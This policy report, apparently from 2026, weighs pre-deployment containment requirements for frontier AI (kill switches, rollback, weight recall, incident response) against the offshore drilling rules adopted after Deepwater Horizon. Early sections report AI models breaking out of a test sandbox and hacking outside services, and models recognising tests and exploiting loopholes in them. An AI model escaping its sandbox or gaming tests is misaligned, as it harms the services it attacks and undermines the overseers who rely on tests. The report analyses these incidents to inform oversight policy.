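# Should AI developers have to prove they can contain a failure before deploying a model?

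## What it means to contain a failure

A containment requirement obliges a company to show, before it starts work that might cause an accident, that it could limit the damage. Since the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, when oil and gas flowed uncontrolled from a well in the Gulf of Mexico, US regulators have approved a deepwater well only if the operator shows that it could cap the well and contain the oil. A comparable rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, would require developers to show before release that they can stop a model, return to an earlier one, recover copies that have spread, and manage the emergency while it lasts.

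The question became more urgent in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That month, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom named a group of experts to advise the state on AI oversight. The proposals under consideration include an emergency shutoff that companies would have to build for frontier models, according to his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Newsom's order does not itself require one yet, as CBS News noted in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

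Testing a model before release has become a weaker guarantee. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI described a milder case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited use by its own staff, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats some incidents as expected even with safeguards in place. It also acknowledges that preparing for unknown incidents is hard, which makes it hard to write a rule requiring such preparation.

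### Prevention and containment

Containing a failure means limiting its harm once it has begun, whereas preventing one means making it less likely to begin. Oil drilling has equipment for both. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and hydraulic rams that sits on top of the well during drilling. If oil or gas starts forcing its way up, the crew closes the preventer, which prevents a blowout if it seals the well. A capping stack is also an assembly of valves, but it is kept in storage until oil is escaping. A ship then lowers it onto the well, and engineers use it to stop or divert the flow.

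In AI, safety training is an example of prevention. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions, which lowers the chance that it will do harm. A halt order, given after somebody notices a model doing something wrong, is an example of containment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and cuts off their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice the problem and agree to act.

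The line between prevention and containment depends on which event counts as the failure. A blowout preventer acts after fluid has started flowing into the well, so an engineer who called that inflow the failure could fairly call the device containment. Drilling convention counts the blowout as the failure, which makes the device prevention. For AI, it is sensible to count from when a model begins to do something harmful that its developer did not intend, or when someone begins to use it for harm. A filter that blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it is then prevention, while cutting off a user who has been getting such answers for a week is containment.

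Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) between how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as the models become more capable and gain more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Total risk can therefore rise even as failures become less frequent, and prevention alone does little to limit the damage a failure could do.

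Engineers generally prefer designing out a hazard to responding to an accident, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) acknowledge in *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for handling dangerous models after release. They still argue for planning a response, since some dangers appear only later, either because the tests missed them or because people find ways to get more out of a model already in use. In their invented example, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send its model each hour, which makes it practical to run the model for long stretches with little supervision. Some people use it that way to destabilize a small country's government. A test of the model at its original release would probably have missed this danger. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services, which curbs the harm without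 shutting the model down.

### The other meaning of "containment"

AI researchers often use "containment" in a different sense, to mean keeping a model inside a restricted environment where it can reach only certain files, tools and networks. "Sandboxing" is the better word for this, but "containment" has this sense in Anthropic's title and in a heading in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* about the need to "contain models in sandboxed environments".

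People who respond to computer security incidents use "containment" in a sense much closer to the oil industry's. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists disconnecting an affected machine and returning to a version of a model known to be safe as examples of containment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also treats containment as one of the responses to an incident, though it describes the boundaries between its classes of containment measures as grey. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) includes a "response and rescue" phase, which aims to limit harm once an emergency has begun, and cites a small precedent. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people after discovering a problem with the results. From here on, this report uses "containment" only to mean limiting a failure under way,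 and refers to sandboxing by that name.

A rule that confused containing a model during testing with containing it after release would address the wrong problem. The July incident began as a failure of sandboxing, and OpenAI responded in part with stronger sandboxes, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But a released model is no longer in the test environment, so a developer could have an excellent sandbox and still have no practiced way of withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use.

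### How people run and reach a model

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They produce answers or actions only when somebody loads them onto suitable computers and runs them, a process called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this without the developer's help.

Most customers of the leading companies never hold a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, or to a cloud provider that hosts the model under an agreement, and receive the output. This gives the developer its main means of control, since the developer or its partner can slow down, alter or refuse any request. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access and to take particular care where another company has the weights, because stopping the model then requires that company's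 cooperation.

Models that developers offer only in this way, keeping the weights under their control, are closed-weight models. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines, and the developer may never learn who has a copy. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues limited their plan to models behind an interface that somebody upstream controls, and judged the restrictions they discussed "largely unenforceable" for openly released models. The developer can't refuse requests to a copy running on someone else's machine because it never receives them.

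A model can also act if it is connected to tools that let it run programs, open web pages or send messages. Such a system, called an agent, works through a task in many steps, using the result of each to choose the next. It may act on other people's machines, as happened at Hugging Face. Stopping inference prevents the agent from choosing another step, but it does not delete a program the agent has left running elsewhere or return data it has already copied.

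Agents also work in large groups. OpenAI assigned 10,000 of them to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famously hard question in mathematics, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At that scale, no person reviews each step before an agent takes it.

The same article describes the stages OpenAI takes a model through. Researchers first train and test it in isolation. In internal deployment, the company's staff use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. In external deployment, the company releases it to customers or the public. With each stage, OpenAI relies less on sandboxing and more on the model's training, filters and monitoring. OpenAI considers the move from research to internal deployment a large change in risk, although the public doesn't see it.

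The main model in the July incident was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, 日本時事新聞 reported, so a requirement that applied only to external deployment would not have covered it.

### The four abilities

The abilities that a developer might have to demonstrate are these:

- A kill switch is any mechanism that quickly stops a model from running or acting, wholly or in part.
- Rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version.
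- Weight recall means recovering, deleting or disabling copies of the weights that others hold.
- Incident response consists of the people, plans and tools that detect a failure, decide what to do, act, and restore service.

A developer could be good at some ways of containing a failure and very bad at others. A company that serves a closed-weight model from its own computers has a fair chance of stopping it quickly, but shutting it down there does nothing to a stolen copy of the weights. Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version is safer and still available.

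An AI system can have many possible kill switches, although the term misleadingly suggests a single button. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible switches at many levels, from the software around a model down to the chips and the power supply. Some are narrow, such as disconnecting one chip, and others are broad, such as disconnecting a data center. The organization with technical control of a switch may be neither the model's developer nor its owner.

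### Three forms a legal requirement can take

Lawmakers can require these abilities in different ways. One is a precondition, a requirement that a company must meet before an activity may begin. Under the drilling rule, for example, an operator must provide evidence that it can contain a blowout before it gets approval to drill. OpenAI has endorsed something similar for part of its own work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But this is a company guideline about training, no regulator checks the documents,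 and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

A standing duty applies for as long as the activity continues. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would create one. Under it, the Secretary of Homeland Security would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut a model down. The bill sets no test that a developer must pass before release, so a company could release a model with a shutdown system that does not work and break the law from the first day without anyone knowing. California's proposal could become either a standing duty or a precondition for release, depending on whether the state requires developers to demonstrate the shutoff before they release a model.

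The third form is a government power to order a company to use its ability to contain a failure. Under the same House bill, after determining that a serious incident has occurred, the Secretary could order the developer to take proportionate action, up to shutting the model down. A shutdown order can work only if someone has already built a way to shut the model down and officials know who should receive the order. Ji and colleagues point out that whoever issues the order must determine the incident's source, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention.

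A single law can combine all three. In practice, they differ in who bears the consequences of not knowing whether a safeguard works. Under a precondition the company does, because it can't launch until the evidence is good enough. Under a standing duty the model is already in use while the regulator finds out, and under an order power the first real test of the switch may come during the emergency.

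## How offshore drilling came to require containment before drilling

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

On April 20, 2010, gas rose through a well that BP was drilling off Louisiana and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the floating rig above it. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. The well, Macondo, lay under nearly a mile of water, and oil flowed from it into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

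The blowout preventer on the seabed failed to seal the well, and BP had to contain the blowout at a depth where nobody had a proven way to do it. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar described the attempts in his *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, issued on July 12, 2010, while oil was still flowing. Crews spent days trying to force the preventer's rams shut with remotely operated vehicles, the unmanned submarines that do manual work at such depths. BP next lowered a containment dome, a steel chamber meant to sit over the leak and funnel the oil up to a ship. Its engineers had not allowed for hydrates, ice-like solids that form when gas meets cold water under high pressure. Hydrates soon formed in the dome and made it buoyant and almost impossible to control.

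BP then pushed a tube into the broken riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig, and collected some of the oil. Meanwhile, a kink in the riser near the wellhead gave way further and became another major leak. After weeks of preparation, BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well to push the oil back down, but that also failed. Crews cut off the riser close to the blowout preventer to fit a cap, but the cut was rougher than planned and the cap fitted badly.

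BP also did not know how much oil was escaping, because it had no equipment in place to measure the flow. Officials first estimated 1,000 barrels a day, then 5,000. In August 2010 the government's scientists estimated that the flow had begun at about 62,000 barrels a day and fallen to 53,000 by the end, for a total of 4.9 million barrels. The federal court that later decided BP's penalty found that the total was 4 million barrels, and that 3.19 million of those had entered the Gulf and BP had collected the rest.

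The flow stopped on July 15, when BP closed the valves of a capping stack that it had built during the spill. Engineers still didn't know whether the well could take the pressure. If the explosion had damaged the steel casing that lines the hole, closing the top could have forced oil out sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where no cap would catch it. They watched the pressure for signs of a leak and kept the valves shut. In August BP pumped mud and cement in from above. In September a relief well started in May reached Macondo, and drillers cemented it from below. The government declared the well dead on September 19.

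If a suitable capping stack had been ready in April, it might have ended the spill in weeks. Crews would still have had to clear the wreckage and cut away the riser, and would have had the same doubts about the casing. But much of the delay came from designing and building equipment while the oil flowed, and a company can do that work before it drills.

### The moratorium and the reasons for it

On May 28, well before the cap went on, Salazar suspended permits and drilling for six months in water more than 500 feet deep. Companies that supply offshore operators sued, and on June 22 a federal court in Louisiana barred him from enforcing the suspension. In the July 12 memorandum he imposed a second suspension, to last until November 30. It was based on equipment instead of depth and covered wells where the blowout preventer sat on the seabed or on a floating facility. The containment rule in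 force today covers the same wells.

He gave three reasons and considered each sufficient. Investigators needed time to find out what had gone wrong, and regulators to write new safety rules. The industry could not contain a deepwater blowout. And the cleanup was using so many ships, crews and floating barriers that too few might remain for a second spill.

He said that if a preventer on the seabed failed, the ability to contain the spill quickly and effectively "does not exist". Oil executives had told Congress that they were unprepared and that BP's methods were largely improvised and untested. A House subcommittee had also compared the response plans of five major oil companies and concluded that the others were no readier than BP.

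The case against a moratorium was reasonable. Salazar acknowledged that deepwater drilling had a good safety record, and he expected the pause to hurt rig workers and the businesses around them. Inspectors who visited 29 rigs after the blowout found no infractions on 27, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its most recent inspections, so passing was limited evidence of safety. Only a few manufacturers made blowout preventers, and new tests had just found problems with the ones on BP's relief wells. Rigs across the Gulf could therefore share a fault that years without an accident had not revealed. Salazar also argued that the rarity of blowouts did not settle whether to pause drilling, because a single one could devastate a region.

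Before 2010, federal regulations already required operators to have a spill response plan and to certify in writing that they could respond to a worst-case discharge from a blowout "to the maximum extent practicable". One executive told Congress that the companies' regional plans looked alike because they all relied on the same resources. Regulators had accepted assurances of a capability that no operator had. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar openly questioned whether the industry had been complying with the regulations at all.

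Even so, he did not insist that the industry finish building a containment system before drilling resumed. He thought it reasonable to require a workable plan for handling a blowout faster and better than BP had. So from the beginning, regulators would judge a company's readiness largely by its documents.

### From a notice to a regulation

In June 2010, while the oil was still flowing, the regulator introduced the first new requirement in a notice, NTL 2010-N06. Operators had to describe the worst blowout their well could produce, the availability of a rig to drill a relief well, and the chance of stopping the flow from the surface.

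Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early. On November 8 his department issued NTL 2010-N10, which made containment part of the permit review. In an NTL, or notice to lessees, the regulator tells companies with offshore leases how it will apply its rules. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Issues Guidance on Corporate Statement of Compliance* (2010), the regulator would evaluate whether each operator had shown that it "has access to, and can deploy" enough equipment to respond promptly to a deepwater blowout. The department presented this as a clarification of existing regulations and said new ones might follow.

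Regulators approved the first deepwater well under the new requirements on February 28, 2011, four and a half months after the moratorium ended. The permit let Noble Energy resume a well in about 6,500 feet of water that it had begun before the moratorium. Noble had contracted for containment equipment with Helix, a company whose ships had worked on the Macondo spill.

The regulator has changed its name several times since. The Minerals Management Service became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) in June 2010. The next year the Interior Department split it, giving safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) and leasing to another bureau. In July 2026 the department reunited the two as the Marine Minerals Administration. All their existing regulations remain in force, as BSEE (2026) told Alaska's tribal leaders in a letter that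 August.

BSEE's website now marks the bureau's notice *NTL 2010-N10* (2010) as expired, but the containment requirement remains in force. BSEE's Well Control Rule of April 2016 incorporated guidance from earlier notices, according to Harvard EELP's regulatory tracker, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026). The same rule created section 250.462 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which now contains the requirement. A company drilling with a blowout preventer on the seabed or on a floating facility must be able to stop a blowout at the seabed or capture what escapes. It cannot receive a drilling permit until the regulator approves its description of how it would do this.

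The first Trump administration revised the Well Control Rule in 2019, and the Biden administration revised it again in 2023, but Section 250.462 remained in force. *Oil and Gas Drilling Operations* (2026), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, gives the section's text as of July 16, 2026, and lists an amendment from 2019 and none since. In February 2026, BSEE proposed a further revision that would give operators longer to begin investigating a failed preventer and reduce some paperwork about outside experts. The changes that Harvard EELP describes do not affect the containment equipment.

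The regulations leave officials some discretion. An operator may ask to use alternative equipment or to depart from a particular drilling requirement. Harvard EELP cites reporting that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers to the Well Control Rule by the time of the 2019 revision, though its tracker doesn't show how many concerned containment.

### What an operator has to show

BOEMRE's *Approval Requirements for Activities That Involve the Use of a Subsea Blowout Preventer* explains the original procedure, and section 250.462 keeps most of it.

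An operator first calculates the worst-case flow, which is the amount that would escape in a day if every reservoir capable of producing oil or gas were open to the hole and flowing freely. It must be ready for a blowout of that size. BOEMRE let companies choose their own method and software, then checked the answer with its own simulations.

The next calculation checks whether the well would hold if someone closed it at the top, which was the engineers' worry in July 2010. During normal drilling, a column of heavy mud presses down on the oil. The operator must assume that a blowout has expelled all the mud and filled the well with much lighter oil and gas. Once a cap closes, the pressure at the seabed is roughly the reservoir's pressure minus the pressure from the weight of that lighter column. Suppose a reservoir at 12,000 pounds per square inch (psi) lies 10,000 feet below the seabed,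 and the oil exerts 0.3 psi per foot of height. The column offsets 3,000 psi, so the cap must hold 9,000 psi. The casing and the rock around the well must also withstand the pressures along its length.

If the well passes, the operator can plan to shut it in with a capping stack. If the well could crack and let oil break through to the seabed, the operator can shut it in only partway. The operator must then plan to bring the remaining oil up to ships, which relieves the pressure, and show that it can capture and store that oil. In such cases BOEMRE would examine the whole route from the well to the storage tanks. A strong, simple well can therefore need much less equipment than a fragile one, which gives companies some reason to design wells that a cap can close.

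The operator then had to describe its equipment. BOEMRE told companies to assume that an explosion or fire had forced the crew off the rig and toppled it, and to explain how they would clear the debris and get back above the well. They had to account for the capping stack or dome, the remotely operated vehicles, the pipes to the surface, the ships that would collect and store the oil, and the control of hydrates, which had made BP's dome fail. Much of the list seems to cover what BP had needed and did not have ready.

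An operator has to show that it has access to this equipment and can deploy it. It can get that access through a contract instead of owning the equipment. BOEMRE also allowed an operator to put the information in a regional containment plan. The operator did not have to repeat it in a revised permit for the same operation unless the available equipment had changed.

NTL 2010-N10 also required each application to include a signed statement in which an authorized company official promised that the company would follow all applicable regulations, including the new drilling safety rule. This made a named person answerable for compliance, but it did not guarantee that the cap would work on that particular well. Section 250.462 itself does not require such a statement.

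The current section also sets no deadline, in hours or days, for a capping stack to reach a well in the Gulf. In 2010 the regulator wanted equipment that could respond "promptly". An official reviewing an application can ask how far away the stack is, but operators and the public cannot tell from the section how quickly a stack must arrive.

So operators have mostly "demonstrated" containment with documents: calculations, an equipment list, and evidence that they have the right to use the equipment and the means to get it to the well. The 2016 rule added physical tests. The critical parts of each capping stack must be operated at least every 104 days and pressurized at least every 210 days. An independent third party must watch the pressure test, along with a BSEE inspector if one is available. If the stack goes out of service or the well's design changes, the operator must have its containment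 abilities reassessed by the regulator.

A capping stack can pass these tests on land, and Section 250.462 does not require the operator to bring it to the well and lower it through thousands of feet of water before drilling starts. Regulators can order an exercise to test that, and have done so in the Gulf, but they do not require a successful exercise for each permit.

### Sharing the equipment

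Oil companies formed two organizations to hold or arrange containment equipment for their members, because a system with its own ships would cost more than many wells are worth and its owner would hope never to use it. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced the Marine Well Containment Company in July 2010, initially committing $1 billion. BP later joined and contributed equipment from the Macondo response. The other organization, HWCG, began as the Helix Well Containment Group and served mainly smaller, independent companies.

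The Marine Well Containment Company built and stored equipment specifically for containment, while HWCG relied more on ships that already worked in the Gulf and could leave their regular jobs in an emergency. HWCG's members also agreed to lend one another people and equipment. Standby equipment should be available when needed, but members pay for it to sit idle. Working ships cost less to keep and have practiced crews, but they may be busy with another well when an emergency occurs.

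Without these bodies, the requirement might have confined deepwater drilling to a handful of the largest companies. Noble, much smaller than the four founders, received the first permit by using Helix's equipment. Sharing also partly brings back the weakness the executive described to Congress, because many plans again depend on the same resources. Two blowouts at once could strain a system that would cope well with one. Each operator still has to do the pressure calculation for its own design, because membership does not guarantee that the equipment suits a given well.

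### Stricter rules for the Arctic

The Gulf has ports, ships and an oil industry close by. A well off northern Alaska may be far from the equipment, and sea ice ends the drilling season. If a well blew out in autumn and crews failed to stop it before the ice returned, oil could flow through the winter with nobody able to reach the well.

Interior's Arctic rule of July 2016 set firm deadlines for this reason. According to a BSEE fact sheet, the rule applies to exploratory wells that companies drill from mobile rigs in the Beaufort and Chukchi Seas. Once drilling passes the first main section of casing, the company must also have a second rig close enough to drill a relief well if the first is lost or disabled. The eCFR text is far more explicit about evidence than the Gulf rule. An operator that relies on someone else's equipment must submit proof of a contract or membership that makes people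 and equipment available around the clock. Operators must also describe their crews' training, and they must carry out exercises, including actual deployment, whenever the regional supervisor directs.

The rule made standard some of the conditions that regulators had placed on Shell's Arctic exploration in the early 2010s, according to Rosen (2026), in *Trump administration mounts second attempt to relax offshore Arctic drilling rules*. Shell had abandoned that program by the time the rule took effect in September 2016. The first Trump administration proposed loosening it in December 2020, and the Biden administration withdrew the proposal six months later. Interior tried again on August 6, 2026. Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026), an article that the site labels as AI-drafted, gives these details of the new proposal:

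| Equipment | Rule in force since 2016 | Proposal of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping stack | Must reach the well within 24 hours | No change to the deadline |
| Containment dome, and system for capturing oil through a cap | Must reach the well within 7 days | No 7-day deadline; the operator could arrange access later in drilling |
| Relief rig | Must be able to finish the job before the ice returns, and within 45 days at most | Optional if the operator installs a shutoff device on the seafloor; otherwise the 45-day limit stays and the ice deadline goes |

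The shutoff device, or subsea isolation device, is seafloor equipment that a remotely operated vehicle can close. An operator installs it in advance, so it could stop a blowout long before a second rig finished a relief well. But the device has to work, and the well has to withstand being closed. The relief rig is the backup if either fails. The current rule already lets an operator propose a substitute for the relief rig if it can "kill and permanently plug" the well, which is a hard standard to meet for a device that only shuts the well at the seafloor.

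The blog Bud's Offshore Energy argues that the relief-rig requirement prevents exploration altogether, adds no environmental protection and makes operations riskier. The requirement is certainly expensive. Interior's own analysis, as Alaska News reports it, attributes nearly all of the proposal's estimated savings, about $161 million a year under the busier of two drilling scenarios, to the relief-rig change. The analysis lists the protection that would be lost as "unquantified", but Macondo suggests that it isn't zero. The cap stopped the oil there, but for weeks nobody could be certain that the well would stay shut, and the relief well was the fallback. The value of a second rig depends on how often a cap or shutoff device would fail when needed, and there is almost no Arctic experience from which to estimate that.

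The law firm Holland & Hart noted in *Interior Proposes Revisions to Streamline Arctic Offshore Drilling* (2026) that Interior does not consider the proposal a wholesale repeal and would keep much of the 2016 framework. Comments were due by October 5, and the existing requirements apply unless Interior completes the change. Either version would need staff to enforce it, and in December 2025 BSEE's Alaska director warned that the office was down to four people, Rosen reported, while the administration was planning several new Arctic lease sales.

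Canada had a similar requirement long before Macondo. Under its same-season relief well policy, a company that wanted to drill in the Canadian Arctic had to show that it could drill a relief well and kill a blowout before the season ended. The National Energy Board, then the regulator, reviewed the policy after the Gulf spill and kept it in 2011, but allowed companies to propose another method that would achieve the same result or better. A moratorium has barred oil development in Canada's Arctic waters since 2019, as Rosen notes, so no company is now drilling under the policy.

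## How well the drilling requirement has worked

Operators mostly satisfy the containment requirement with documents, so a drilling permit is weak evidence that anyone could cap the well. Full-scale exercises are better evidence. Crews in the Gulf of Mexico have placed a capping stack on a simulated deepwater well within about a week, whereas BP needed nearly three months to close Macondo. Nobody seems to have had to use one on a real subsea blowout since Macondo.

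### Full-scale drills

The first drill began on July 24, 2012. BSEE officials arrived unannounced at the office of Marty Massey, who ran the Marine Well Containment Company, to see him about the capping stack, E&P reported. The company had to move the stack, which was 30 feet tall and weighed 100 tons, from storage near Houston to a site nearly 200 miles offshore. Shell played the part of the well's operator.

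Crews lowered the stack through nearly 7,000 feet of water and latched it onto a simulated wellhead. This took 4 days, 18 hours and 45 minutes, according to BSEE's *Deepwater Containment Drill Update, July 29, 2012* (2012). They then closed the stack and held it under pressure for 20 minutes, the Journal of Petroleum Technology reported. BSEE noted one problem, with securing the mats for the unit that supplies hydraulic fluid to close the stack, and crews worked around it.

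Noble Energy carried out the second drill in 2013 with a stack from HWCG, the other containment group. Rough weather stopped work for two days, BSEE reported. In May 2023, BSEE ordered two more drills, by Beacon Offshore Energy and Chevron (BSEE 2023).

| Drill | Water depth | Test pressure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, July 2012 | Nearly 7,000 feet | 10,000 psi | Just under 5 days to attach the stack, 7 days in all |
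| Noble, April–May 2013 | More than 5,000 feet | 8,400 psi | About 7 days |
| Beacon, May 2023 | About 6,000 feet | 12,500 psi | 3 days 16 hours |
| Chevron, May 2023 | About 6,000 feet | 12,500 psi | 4 days 14 hours |

The distances were realistic. Hartley says the site of an unannounced Chevron drill, apparently the 2023 one, was more than 500 miles from the stack's shore base.

In other ways the drills were much easier than an emergency. The "wellhead" was a pile already standing in the seabed, with no oil or gas coming out of it and no sunken rig on top. The 2012 scenario did cover debris removal and oil collection, but according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise*, it tested whether the operator could obtain the equipment for these tasks and schedule its deployment. In a real blowout, ships might also have to work above a plume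 of oil and gas. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, expects the ships' operators to plan for this, according to its *Source control planning and procedures* (2021).

The drills were also less of a surprise than "unannounced" suggests. The 2012 drill took months to plan because regulators and companies first had to agree on the method and on what would count as success. Massey's company also ran about 20 smaller exercises with its members that year. Crews would also have the benefit of this practice in a real emergency, but the benefit fades. BSEE ordered the 2023 drills partly because many experienced people had left industry and government since 2012, and the containment groups had changed their equipment and procedures.

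All four drills succeeded, which is good evidence that the equipment can work at these depths. But four drills are too few to establish whether it would fail one time in five or one time in a hundred. A system that failed one time in five would still pass all four drills about 41% of the time, and one that failed half the time would pass them all about 6% of the time.

### The audit for Congress

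The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012) that the industry had become much better at responding to a blowout. The report was published five months before the first full-scale drill. Every operator that had received a permit under the new requirement had a contract with at least one of the two containment groups. Most of the equipment was adapted from technology that offshore crews already used, and the Gulf had enough ships and stacks to provide some backup.

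Interior had also introduced a software tool for checking whether a well would hold if a cap closed it. The auditors reported that, according to Interior officials, operators strengthened a well design because of the tool's results on at least 12 occasions. This may be the best evidence that requiring a demonstration before drilling changed what companies did, since those improvements didn't depend on a blowout happening.

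GAO was more critical of how Interior judged the plans. Officials used a one-page checklist to assess, for example, whether a plan dealt adequately with debris removal, but they had no criteria for what was adequate and relied on their own expertise. They had watched tests of the Gulf's capping stacks, but had no regular inspection schedule and had not specified which tests the equipment must pass. They also relied on operators to tell them when equipment was unavailable.

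Interior had included a subsea blowout in only two of its unannounced spill drills and had not tested most operators at all. GAO concluded there was "limited assurance" that operators were ready. It recommended a timetable for further drills, and Interior agreed.

Interior officials told the auditors that they would have a testing process by June 2012. But *Subsea Capping Stack Technology Requirements*, a study for the regulator, BSEE, found in February 2016 that the United States still had no regulations or inspection criteria for capping stacks. The government had been approving wells on the basis of this equipment without setting a test for it. In April 2016, almost six years after the Macondo blowout, the government introduced the periodic tests now in the regulations.

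### Shell's Arctic dome

Shell's plans to drill off northern Alaska in 2012 included a containment dome as a further backup to its capping stack. In a September test in the sheltered waters of Puget Sound, in Washington State, the dome sank too fast and water pressure crushed part of it.

Interior had allowed Shell to drill only the upper sections of its wells until the containment system was ready. After the accident, Shell gave up on drilling into oil-bearing rock that season.

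The requirement worked as it should. Before the trial, the dome would have looked as good on paper as the rest of the plan. The trial took place near a port, with no oil in the water, so the worst consequence of the fault was a lost drilling season. If Interior had accepted a description of the dome and let Shell drill, the company might have discovered the fault above a leaking well in the Arctic.

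Shell might never have needed the dome. BSEE confirmed that the company's Arctic capping stack passed a separate test at pressures higher than any Shell expected there. But GAO had warned that Alaska lacked the spare ships and equipment available in the Gulf, so Shell would have struggled to replace a backup that failed. Interior's August 2026 proposal to drop the seven-day deadline for domes would reduce the incentive to keep a working dome nearby.

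### No real blowout to judge by

No capping stack appears to have closed a subsea blowout since Macondo. Oil Spill Response Limited (OSRL), a cooperative owned by oil companies, keeps four stacks ready in Norway, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa. OSRL's *Capping Stacks* mentions their use in exercises but not in an actual blowout.

The lack of real cases isn't evidence for or against the equipment. A capping stack can't stop a blowout from starting, so the years without another Macondo are mostly due to prevention or luck. The stronger well designs that GAO reported are an exception, since they may help prevent blowouts.

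Macondo therefore remains the most important real test. BP's stack stopped the oil in harder conditions than any drill has reproduced, although crews had by then spent weeks learning about the well. The next crisis may be quite different. Ben Malina of the well-control company Wild Well told the Journal of Petroleum Technology in 2013 that it could come from a well already producing oil, and that the circumstances "are never the same."

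Industry leaders have been more confident. In *Five years after BP spill, industry touts ability to respond* (2015), Don Armijo, then head of the Marine Well Containment Company, said the equipment would work as expected in a real event. He may well be right, but the drills can't show that it would.

### How much oil an earlier cap would save

Closing a well quickly can prevent most of a spill. Suppose a well flows at a constant rate and crews without ready-made equipment would need 87 days to stop it, as at Macondo. If a cap closes the well on day 15 instead, oil flows for 72 fewer days, which avoids about 83% of the spill (72 ÷ 87).

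Based on the government's estimate of 4.9 million barrels, about 845,000 barrels would escape and the other 4.1 million would stay in the ground. The flow at Macondo fell over time, so slightly more oil escaped per day early on. If the flow had declined evenly from 62,000 barrels a day to 53,000, about 82% of the oil would stay in the ground.

The 15-day figure is an assumption that allows roughly a week for what crews did in the drills and another for clearing wreckage and anything else the drills left out. Far from the Gulf, transporting the equipment alone could take that long. For drilling off Nova Scotia, BP Canada estimated that a capping stack would take 12 to 19 days to arrive from Norway and that capping would take another 1 to 13 days, the National Observer reported. The total of 13 to 32 days would be 63% to 85% shorter than the same 87 days.

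The calculation leaves out the 11 workers who died at Macondo. The explosion killed them at the start, so no cap could have arrived in time to save them.

It also assumes that crews can close the well completely. Petroleum News' *The science behind Macondo well capping* explains that a leak through the seabed at Macondo would have been much harder to deal with than the original one. If a well is too weak to shut in, ships have to collect part of the flow. In 2012 the two Gulf groups told GAO that their ships could handle up to 60,000 barrels of liquid a day, slightly less than Macondo's estimated flow at the start. By 2015 the Marine Well Containment Company had an expanded system that could handle 100,000. NOPSEMA describes capping as the fastest way to regain control of a well, but considers the operation complete only after crews have killed the well, most likely through a relief well.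 It expects crews to work on the cap and the relief well at the same time.

The damage from an oil spill depends on where and when it happens as well as on how much oil is spilled. A smaller spill close to a marsh in the breeding season could do more harm than a larger one far out to sea.

The 83% is the benefit of having the equipment, and the regulation deserves only part of the credit for companies having it. The founders of the Marine Well Containment Company announced it four months before Interior made containment part of the permit review. They had watched BP's disaster and had their own reasons to prepare. The regulation probably did more to bring in companies that would otherwise have gone without the equipment, and to keep everyone paying after memory of the spill faded.

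### What it has cost

The Marine Well Containment Company had spent more than $1 billion on equipment by 2013, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Much of that went on a specially built riser for bringing oil to the surface. *The evolution and advancement of the capping stack*, the company's article in Offshore Engineer, reports that regulators had approved 119 drilling permits relying on its system by the end of August that year. The equipment spending works out to more than $8 million a permit, a figure that would fall as more wells shared the equipment. This excludes running costs, HWCG's spending and full-scale drills, which the journal expected to be rare because they are expensive.

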